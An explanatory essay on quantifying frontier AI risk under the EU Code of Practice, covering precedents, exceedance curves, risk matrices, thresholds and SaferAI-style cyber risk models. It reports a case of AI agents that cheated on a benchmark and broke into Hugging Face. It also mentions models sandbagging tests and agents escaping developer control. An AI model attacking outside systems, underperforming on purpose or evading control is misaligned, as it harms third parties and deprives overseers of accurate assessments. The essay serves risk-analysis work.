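When a harm occurs for the first time, the estimate of its probability may change less than people expect. With no events in 60 trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability is 4.9%, and with one event it is 7.7%. The larger change is at the bottom of the range, because the event rules out a probability of zero. Until then, anyone who thought the harm impossible could cite the record as evidence.

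An incident also provides details that no scenario could. Before July 2026, an assessor could only guess how a group of AI agents might come to attack an outside company. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in identified a motive, a sequence of steps and warnings that people had missed. Testers can now recreate those conditions and measure how often other models behave the same way.

Axios reported that OpenAI changed several of its safety practices after the break-in and after finding that Astra might be Critical. Under the Code, a serious incident can oblige a provider to reassess its whole safety framework. Such an incident can also set a precedent for other companies, because the obligation can arise from an incident involving another company's model if the two models are similar enough.

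Assessors still have to decide what the new precedent covers. If they define it as "agents cheating on ExploitGym", OpenAI can remove the risk by changing one test. If they define it as "AI systems escaping human control", they may treat a break-in at a software company as evidence about far worse disasters that it barely resembles. A reasonable definition is in between, such as "agents that attack outside systems when they can't complete a task as intended". It covers both AISI's and OpenAI's cases, and it applies to any company that gives capable agents difficult tasks and a possible route to the internet.

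## Probability and severity: frequent small harms and rare disasters

After looking for precedents, the assessor has to record how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The Code's first draft gave three possible values for this entry, but no examples or cut-offs. A chatbot that often makes small mistakes in people's tax returns would be a low-impact, high-probability risk, and a model that helps someone release a pathogen would be a high-impact, low-probability one. The third value, "high expected impact", presumably describes a risk whose probability multiplied by its severity is large.

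Before using these values, the assessor has to choose a period, because a 1% chance of disaster each year becomes a 26% chance over 30 years. The assessor also has to decide whether "impact" means the harm to each person or the total harm. If tax mistakes cost 50 million people EUR 20 each, hardly anyone will notice, but the total is EUR 1 billion.

### Why "ratio" is an awkward name

Dividing a risk's probability by its severity, as the draft's term "probability-severity ratio" implies, is a poor way to measure this dimension. Three hypothetical risks show why.

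| Risk | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected harm a year | Probability per EUR 1 million of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional outage | 0.5 | EUR 20 million | EUR 10 million | 0.025 |
| Continental disaster | 0.0001 | EUR 100 billion | EUR 10 million | 0.000000001 |
| Minor fault | 0.05 | EUR 2 million | EUR 0.1 million | 0.025 |

The outage and the disaster have the same expected harm, but their ratios differ by a factor of 25 million. The minor fault has the same ratio as the outage but only one hundredth of its expected harm. The ratio therefore shows whether a risk is closer to a frequent nuisance or a rare catastrophe, but not how much harm to expect.

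"High expected impact" depends on the product of probability and severity, so it isn't a ratio. It can also overlap with the other values. If the continental disaster had a 1% yearly probability, its expected harm would be EUR 1 billion a year, and an assessor could reasonably record it as both "high impact with low probability" and "high expected impact". Recording probability and severity separately avoids the problem.

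### Scenarios, expected harm and the exceedance curve

Most risks can lead to several outcomes of different sizes, so even two numbers are too few. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described a risk by answering three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the full set of triplets:

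R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick added a scenario called "other" for everything the analyst has not thought of. Critics of nuclear safety studies had objected that no list of accidents could be complete. Analysts must now discuss how probable the unlisted accidents are, and one piece of evidence is that none has happened yet. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches the triplets with this extra scenario.

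Here is an invented set of scenarios for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, leaving out "other" for simplicity. At most one happens in a year.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Contribution to expected harm | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 0.3 | EUR 1 million | EUR 0.3 million | 0.3542 |
| One hospital group | 0.05 | EUR 20 million | EUR 1 million | 0.0542 |
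| Hospitals across a country | 0.004 | EUR 1 billion | EUR 4 million | 0.0042 |
| Hospitals in several countries | 0.0002 | EUR 50 billion | EUR 10 million | 0.0002 |

Expected harm is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability, here EUR 15.3 million a year. Plotting the last column against the size of the loss gives an exceedance curve, which Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. The area under the curve equals the expected harm.

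In this example, attacks hit a single hospital in 85% of the years with an attack, but the attack on several countries contributes 65% of the expected harm. Preventing every single-hospital attack would reduce expected harm by 2%, while halving the probability of the largest attack would reduce it by 33%. An assessor who considered only the most common attacks would probably choose the wrong safeguard.

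Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as "probability times consequence", because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred "probability and consequence". Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly describes a quantified risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes. But ESRB (2020), a paper on cyber risk from the EU's financial-stability board, presented risk as a product and noted that the concept endures.

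Two exceedance curves can also cross, which means that neither option is safer for every size of loss. Suppose hospitals can either share one well-protected AI model or use many weaker ones. The shared model might cause fewer small failures but make it more likely that every hospital fails at once. The choice then depends on how much the hospitals mind the largest losses. Ranking the options by expected harm gives a single answer but leaves out this tradeoff.

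The curve is uncertain because nobody knows the probabilities exactly. Kaplan and Garrick recommended drawing a family of curves at different confidence levels. For example, the analyst would be 90% confident that the true frequencies do not exceed the 90% curve.

### What severity has to include

The losses discussed so far are all in euros, as in the sample grid of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* mentions material damage, ecological damage, injuries and deaths as possible consequences, and explains that many engineering applications also express them in money. This is convenient because expected harm can then be measured in euros per year.

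As well as financial loss, a severity entry should cover deaths and injuries, breaches of people's rights, the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible. Suppose a government uses an AI model that wrongly flags 20,000 people for benefit fraud, and each loses EUR 2,000. The government can repay the total of EUR 40 million, but that figure doesn't reflect that officials punished 20,000 people without a fair hearing.

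The reach of a harm is easy to count twice. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) calculates the expected harm from one AI agent as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", or how far the harm spreads. For example, a 0.1% chance of an error that costs each of 2 million customers EUR 500 has an expected harm of EUR 1 million. If the assessor has already entered the total loss of EUR 1 billion as the severity, multiplying by the number of customers would count them twice.

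Irreversible harm is more severe than the initial damage suggests. A hospital can restore deleted records from a backup, but nobody can make a patient's psychiatric notes private again after a gang has published them. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, neither detecting irreversible harm nor trying to reverse it can replace prevention. This result follows largely from their assumption that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action, and their paper is preliminary and uses illustrative numbers. Where the assumption holds, prevention is still necessary because an alarm raised after the notes are online comes too late to keep them private.

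### Adding up unlike harms

To combine deaths and money in one total, an assessor has to decide how much money a death is worth. Suppose a provider can afford only one of two safeguards. One would prevent ten expected deaths, and the other would prevent EUR 50 million in expected losses. The financial safeguard is better if the provider values a death at EUR 3 million, but the life-saving one is better if the value is EUR 8 million. The evidence about the safeguards is the same in both cases, so better measurement can't settle the choice.

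Lists of severe harms can imply such values even if nobody discusses them. California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk list 50 deaths or serious injuries alongside $1 billion of property damage, or $20 million per casualty. OpenAI's definition of severe harm lists thousands of casualties alongside hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or roughly $100 million per casualty. The legislators and OpenAI probably didn't intend these figures as exchange rates, but anyone who treats the two harms in either definition as equally bad is using them that way.

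Rights are even harder to value in money, because many people think that no sum justifies violating them. Kaplan and Garrick's method allows an assessor to treat each kind of damage as a separate dimension of the consequence. An AI provider could therefore report deaths, financial losses and rights violations separately, and set a limit for each. If it combines them into a single total, it should publish the weights so that others can check whether different weights would reverse the decision.

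### Risk matrices and how they go wrong

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. The assessor finds the cell that fits a risk and reads off its colour or rating. Matrices are popular because they are quick to use and don't require precise numbers.

A single cell of a risk matrix can contain risks with very different expected harms. If a cell covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and losses from EUR 1 billion to EUR 10 billion, the expected harm can be anywhere from EUR 10 million to EUR 1 billion. Louis Anthony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

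Cox also showed that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. In an example with the same structure as one of his, a two-by-two matrix divides probability at 50% and loss at EUR 50 million. It rates a risk "low" if both values are below these thresholds, "medium" if one is above and "high" if both are.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors | 60% | EUR 15 million | Medium | EUR 9 million |
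| Occasional failures | 40% | EUR 35 million | Low | EUR 14 million |
| Serious breach | 15% | EUR 60 million | Medium | EUR 9 million |

The risk with the lowest rating has the highest expected harm. For all three risks, the probability (as a fraction) plus the loss (in units of EUR 100 million) equals 0.75. For any risk that meets this condition, a "medium" rating means an expected harm below EUR 12.5 million and a "low" rating means one above it. If two such risks have different ratings, the matrix always misidentifies which is worse, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

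The error arises because the risks on this line become less probable as they become more severe. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains his proof, stresses that negative correlations of this kind are common. An assessor would expect one from the draft's pairing of frequent small harms with rare disasters. In an extract from his paper quoted by the software company Wolters Kluwer, Cox also says that matrices can be very useful when the more severe risks are also more probable.

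People also design matrices badly. The *Journal of Petroleum Technology* reported that most papers examined in one review coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Definitions can be inconsistent too. Wolters Kluwer compares two definitions of "improbable", one requiring that an event be practically unrealistic and the other requiring only a rare combination of factors.

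Another error is to number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores, which can make rare disasters look less important than they are. Suppose the bands start at 0.01% and EUR 1 million, and each step up multiplies the probability or the loss by ten. A 0.01% chance of losing EUR 10 billion scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a 1% chance of losing EUR 100 million scores 3 × 3 = 9, even though both have an expected harm of EUR 1 million. On a scale like this, the assessor should add the scores, which gives 6 for both.

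An assessor who needs a matrix for a presentation can limit the errors its colours cause by putting the estimated numbers in each cell and ranking the risks by those numbers.

### Risks that don't fit on a grid

A risk can't be placed on a grid of probability and severity if nobody can estimate its probability. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn tried to solve this problem in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). Besides probability and damage, they considered how uncertain both are, how far the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how long it is delayed, whether it is fairly distributed and how strongly the public reacts. They sorted risks into six classes named after figures from Greek mythology. They weren't writing about general-purpose AI, so the examples here are only illustrations.

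| Class | Main features | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Severe damage, low probability, both fairly well known | A failure at a data centre that many hospitals rely on |
| Cyclops | Severe damage, uncertain probability | A novice uses a model to make a known pathogen |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | AI agents escape their developer's control |
| Pandora | Damage that is widespread, lasting and hard to reverse, with uncertain effects | AI-written errors spread through scientific records |
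| Cassandra | Severe damage, high probability, long delay | Professionals slowly lose skills they have handed to AI |
| Medusa | Low damage and low probability by experts' estimates, but strong public fear | A chatbot with no tools threatens to escape |

For Damocles and Cyclops risks, Klinke and Renn mainly recommended reducing the potential for disaster and learning more about its probability. For Pythia and Pandora, they recommended precaution, and for Cassandra and Medusa, public discussion to build awareness or trust.

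The draft's "high impact with low probability" describes a Damocles risk well but a Cyclops risk poorly, because it would make an unknown probability look reassuringly low. An assessor can record "high impact, probability unknown" instead, since the draft's values are not exhaustive. The weakness of the six classes is that a risk can have features of several, so the criteria are probably more useful than the names. Loss of control, for example, might be a Pythia risk because so much about it is uncertain, and a Pandora risk because it could be permanent.

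### Heavy tails

Expected harm can be difficult to measure even with a long record of incidents. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if extreme losses, though rare, are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The distributions of deaths from wars and pandemics are well-known examples.

Suppose that of every 1,000 AI incidents, 990 cost EUR 100,000 each, nine cost EUR 10 million each and one costs EUR 10 billion. The average is about EUR 10.2 million, roughly 100 times the cost of a typical incident. Without the largest incident, the average is about EUR 190,000. Someone who studies 100 incidents has a 90% chance of not seeing a EUR 10 billion one, and would then underestimate the average by a factor of more than 50.

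Statisticians often describe heavy tails with a power law. In its simplest form, the chance that a loss is at least x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss in the model and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.1, the largest 1% of losses account for about 66% of the expected loss. If α is 1 or less, the model's average loss is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling, so their average is finite, but any estimate of it then depends heavily on how high the assessor sets the ceiling.

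Nobody has records of enough large AI incidents to establish how quickly the probability of an incident falls as its severity rises. If it falls slowly, rare disasters could account for most of the expected harm, and better estimates of common incidents wouldn't help much. That possibility is a good reason to show the exceedance curve (the probability of harm above each level) as well as the average, and to estimate how much harm the worst scenario considered would do.

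### Whether catastrophe should count for more

Even when an assessor has good estimates of expected harm, some people think a catastrophe should receive extra weight. They would give a 0.0001 chance of losing EUR 100 billion more weight than a 0.5 chance of losing EUR 20 million, although the expected loss is EUR 10 million in both cases.

Insurance illustrates one reason to give rare disasters more weight than their expected loss suggests. A person with EUR 100,000 who faces a 1% chance of losing EUR 90,000 has an expected loss of EUR 900. But if each halving of the person's wealth is equally bad, it is worth paying up to about EUR 2,280 to avoid the risk, because losing the last few thousand euros hurts much more than losing the first few. Similarly, a society can absorb a series of small losses, but a single huge one may destroy the hospitals, courts and companies it needs to recover,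 and may leave it no chance to learn from the mistake.

Regulators have sometimes given extra weight to large accidents. For many years, Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites limited the probability of an accident killing ten or more people to 1 in 100,000 a year, and of one killing 100 or more to 1 in 10 million. The limit was therefore 100 times stricter for ten times as many deaths, whereas weighting each expected death equally would have made it only ten times stricter.

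Opponents reply that this undervalues people who die one at a time. Suppose a budget can either prevent ten expected deaths a year from bad medical advice or remove a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 500,000 people. The disaster accounts for five expected deaths a year. Anyone who gives its victims more than twice the normal weight will choose to prevent the disaster, and on average five more people will die each year. It is hard to see why the number of other victims should matter to the person who dies or to their family.

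Giving severe harms extra weight also increases the influence of the least reliable numbers. Anyone can make a speculative scenario look more important by assuming it would do more harm. Hugging Face raised a similar practical concern about the first draft, arguing that the effort devoted to the draft's chosen categories would probably leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence.

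The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Much of the case for extra weight concerns real consequences that a crude death count leaves out, such as collapsed hospitals and lost chances to recover. An assessor should include these in severity, but adding a multiplier as well would count them twice. Once severity is complete, the argument for equal weight is strong as long as society can recover. It is much weaker for losses that nobody could recover from, because saving more people in an average year matters little if one disaster ends civilisation. A separate limit on the probability of such losses deals with this better than a multiplier does, and it doesn't require anyone to assign a value to the end of civilisation.

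### Deciding what is acceptable

An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether an estimated risk is tolerable. The first draft of the Code already contained a version of such a rule. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), signatories would have sorted the sources of risk into "tiers of severity" and assigned safeguards to each tier.

The final Code kept tiers but based them on model capabilities. Providers may also include propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. For systemic risks other than the four the Code specifies, they may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. Providers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, which gives them time to prepare the next set of safeguards.

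Each risk has to be acceptable, and so does the overall systemic risk, because small risks add up. If a model poses ten independent risks, each with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is almost 10%. A provider that checked each risk only against its own limit would miss the combined risk.

The Code lets providers choose how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, saw some protection in requiring them to choose in advance, since a provider then can't quietly relax its standard when a release is due. It also reported that almost all companies had failed to define acceptable risk thresholds, and that commercial interests could easily make them less cautious.

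Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to any fixed limit. They argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for its benefits, and only if there is no safer way to get them. A large risk can be worth taking for a large benefit, and a tiny one can be unacceptable if someone could remove it cheaply. This is good advice for someone choosing among their own risks, but an AI provider receives much of the benefit while strangers bear much of the risk. A fixed limit gives those strangers some protection, and the provider can still compare the costs and benefits of the options within it.

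### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size. Safety regulators in other industries already use such limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit is a single point that the exceedance curve must pass below.

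Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for similar limits in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a model might be allowed to raise by no more than a given number of percentage points the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they address the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

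A model's capability can trigger the need for safeguards, and a risk threshold can then determine how effective they must be. Suppose, for example, that a provider allows its model to add at most 0.0001 a year to the expected number of attacks that kill 1,000 or more people. It estimates that people will make 100 attempts a year and that the model's help raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would add an expected 0.01 attacks a year, 100 times the limit. The provider must therefore keep the model from helping with at least 99% of the attempts.

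Publishing the model's weights would remove the filters and push the risk over the limit, even though the model's capability tier would stay the same. The risk can also change after release without any change in capability. If the number of attempts rises tenfold, a provider whose filter blocks 99% of them would need to block 99.9% to stay within the limit, but a company that checks only capabilities would see no reason to act.

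Capability thresholds can still be reasonable. A company can test whether its model helps with a laboratory task, but the 100 attempts and the 0.01 percentage points may each be wrong by a factor of ten. If both are too low by that much, the true risk is 100 times the estimate. A capability threshold avoids this false precision, but choosing one still requires assumptions about attackers and safeguards. Writing down the risk threshold makes those assumptions visible, so others can correct them.

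Later proposals have kept this combination. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a tolerable level of risk and translates it into pairs of measurable indicators. When a model reaches a given level of danger, its safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness. There is still no agreement on the numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies unresolved problems in both the choice of criteria and the decision to accept a risk.

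Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung thought that regulators should ultimately set the thresholds, and the way risks add up across companies supports their view. If ten providers each add a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the same disaster, they can each stay within their own limits while the public faces an extra yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. Only someone responsible for the total risk can decide whether it is too high and how much of it each company may add.

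## How probability and severity are estimated for frontier AI

A limit on the yearly probability of a disaster is useful only if someone can estimate that probability. AI companies mostly publish measurements of what their models can do, such as the share of hacking exercises a model solves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats these scores as inputs to a risk estimate. Turning these scores into an estimate requires a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capability to a harm and assigns a number to each step.

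The assessor also has to define the event. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million leads to serious harm, and people have 10 million conversations a year. The probability of harm is 0.0001% per conversation, but the probability of at least one harm during the year is over 99.99%. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains how the choice between such definitions alone can turn a low risk into a high one. Choosing the top rather than the bottom of an uncertain range can do the same, so a published estimate should state both choices.

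### From a scenario to a set of numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method they developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They choose risk scenarios, break each into quantities, estimate those quantities for a world without AI, select evidence about what AI models can do, use it to estimate how AI changes each quantity, and combine the results into a distribution. So far they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, though they intend it for all four risks the Code specifies.

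A scenario combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists of each give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems. They favour attacks that were common in the past and those that AI seems likely to help. They admit this biases the selection towards familiar attacks, but they expected novel ones to be a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months.

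Seven months after the method was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't refute the judgement behind the method, because ordinary cybercrime does far more damage, but a list drawn mainly from past attacks would probably have missed this break-in.

Each scenario has four main quantities: the number of actors, the number of attempts per actor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Multiplying the first three gives the expected number of successful attacks, and multiplying all four gives the expected harm per year.

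To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divide it into its essential steps. They take these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving through it. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. Here is a simplified version of the estimate for gangs that attack hospitals, with invented numbers.

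| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per gang a year | 10 | 14 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then reaching the records | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking them | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | EUR 2 million | EUR 2.2 million |
| Expected harm a year | EUR 24 million | EUR 92.4 million |

No quantity rises by more than 40%, but expected harm nearly quadruples.

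Dividing an attack into smaller steps usually makes each one easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most. But if the steps are too small, experts may estimate them with different attacks in mind. One may picture gangs getting in through stolen passwords while another pictures faulty software, and multiplying their estimates may not give the probability of any attack that anyone would carry out. Murray and colleagues stop dividing once an expert can reasonably estimate the step.

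### Where the numbers come from

The researchers estimate the baseline, the "without AI" column, from past frequencies, incident reports and similar cases, and a specialist then reviews it. To test this review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one risk model, along with the reasoning for them, before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer. The baseline data is also often poor, because attackers rarely report their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

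There is much less data on biological attacks than on cyberattacks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), cyber experts can consult decades of incident records, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never occurred.

Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks for the "with AI" column. Cybench has 40 hacking competition exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five. They then ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve one of these tasks and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts estimate the chance that a gang with full access to that model would get into the network.

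The experts' answers for the five tasks form a curve that links benchmark results to real attacks. When a new AI model comes out, an assessor can look up its level on the curve without consulting the experts again. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) piloted this on a single step, malware creation, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

The questioning follows the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s to collect expert judgements in rounds. Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their numbers privately. Asking experts to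 state their own confidence, rather than to give a range they are 90% sure of, is meant to reduce overconfidence.

### Combining the estimates

A Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities with arrows showing which ones affect which others. In this method, the benchmark scores are at the top, and entering a different score changes the estimates below. When every step of an attack must succeed, the researchers multiply the probabilities, as in the table. When either of two independent routes is enough, they calculate the chance of success as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For example, a gang with a 30% chance of getting in through faulty software and a 20% chance of getting in by tricking staff has a 44% chance if it tries both.

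Each entry in a real risk model is a range of possible values, some more likely than others. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of gangs, the researchers fit a curve whose average is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the minimum, b the maximum and m the most likely value. An expert who is sure that there are between 10 and 90 gangs, and thinks 20 most likely, has an average of 30. The average exceeds the best guess because there is more room for error above 20 than below it.

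A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the expected harm. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution. A researcher can then report, for example, 90% confidence that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year.

That statement describes the experts' uncertainty about the average, not how much harm varies from year to year. Suppose every expert is certain that an attack costing EUR 1 billion happens once a century. Expected harm is then EUR 10 million a year, and the simulation gives that figure every time. Yet most years have no damage, and one year in the century has a hundred times the average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. An assessor therefore still needs an exceedance curve to show how likely the largest losses are.

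### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench.

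Estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025. Harm from amateur phishing rose by the largest proportion. The estimates were significantly higher still with the hypothetical model. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four main quantities explained most of the increase across all the scenarios. AI models have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the estimates for the hypothetical model may now be more relevant.

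The researchers reported each increase as a multiple of the baseline, with an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the simulated values. Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. In that scenario, a minority of very high values pulled the average increase above the interquartile range, so the average alone gives a poor idea of what most of the simulations produced.

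The estimates assume that attackers can use the AI model without restriction and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions tend to make the estimates too high. If a provider's safeguards kept 80% of gangs from using the model, most of the increase would disappear. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could still get around them, even in the leading models. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

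### How errors build up

Suppose an assessor estimates expected harm by multiplying five quantities and, for each one, is 90% confident that the true value is between a third of the best guess and three times it. The uncertainty of the product depends on whether the errors are related.

Independent errors partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which makes the product uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all five errors are perfectly correlated, none of them cancel and the factor is 3^5, or 243. The table shows what this means for a central estimate of EUR 10 million a year, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

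| Relation between the errors | Factor | 90% range for expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | EUR 0.9 million to EUR 117 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 70 | EUR 0.14 million to EUR 700 million |
| All move together | 243 | EUR 0.04 million to EUR 2.4 billion |

The average changes even more than the range. It is about EUR 30 million if the errors are independent and about EUR 2.6 billion if they move together, even though the five best guesses are the same in both cases. Capping the damage at a realistic level would lower the second figure, but the assumption about correlation could still matter more than any of the guesses.

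The errors are likely to be related. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. The report found that most current risk models still assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. Estimating the relations is a lot of work, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45.

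The SaferAI method partly addresses this problem. The simulation uses one expert's answers at a time, which preserves an expert's tendency to give high values at every step. Making each step's probability depend on the previous step also helps, since a gang that has already broken into a computer network is probably skilled enough to move through it. But neither measure corrects a mistake that all the experts share. If testers fail to draw out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly in tests, the estimates for many steps will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure, once included in the risk model's network, would outweigh every other number.

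### How well experts do

For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The single ransomware scenario had ten quantities, with five benchmark tasks for each, so each expert was asked for up to 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI. Between the rounds, forecasters with strong track records led an online discussion.

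The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a damage estimate has no upper limit. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard.

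The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always did. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some of them were probably overconfident or underconfident. This check measures consistency and can't show who was right, since all nine might be far from the truth.

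*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study with a much larger panel, in which 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years. Averaging 272 independent answers reduces random error by a factor of about 16, compared with 3 for nine answers. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the experts make, and a survey covering many kinds of risk can't examine each attack step by step.

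The best way to test these estimates would be to compare them with later events. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is not yet possible for catastrophic AI risks, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly recorded. No published forecast from this kind of risk model seems to have passed such a test.

A small study can still reveal bad assumptions. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial around success rates that were about three times too high without AI and eight times too high with it. They needed those figures only to choose the size of the trial, and a formal expert panel might have made better estimates, but the task was also much simpler than a biological attack.

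### Language models as simulated experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study usually takes three to four months, and that a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants occupied several hundred experts over several years. An AI company that releases a new model every few months can't wait that long, so some researchers ask language models to act as the experts.

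In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds. It produced all the estimates of AI's effects for eight of the nine scenarios, and a human specialist checked them for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario that human experts also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

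Some of the simulated experts' estimates were also odd. They sometimes estimated that an AI model able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier tasks. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, their estimates implied that the AI of October 2025 reduced the risk. The reason they gave was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

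Murray and colleagues found that another cause was the simulated experts' ranges, which were often much narrower than those in the baseline and can lower an estimate. For example, the baseline range for the number of gangs is 10 to 90, with 20 most likely, which gives an average of 30. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 22 but gives a range of 15 to 29, the average falls to 22. The calculation then shows a decrease even though the expert thinks AI increases the number of gangs.

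Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed a simulated panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to predict the missing one. On three benchmarks, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels' predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98.

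The panels' ranges were much less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the errors were largest when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, because estimates are most needed for models that outperform their predecessors.

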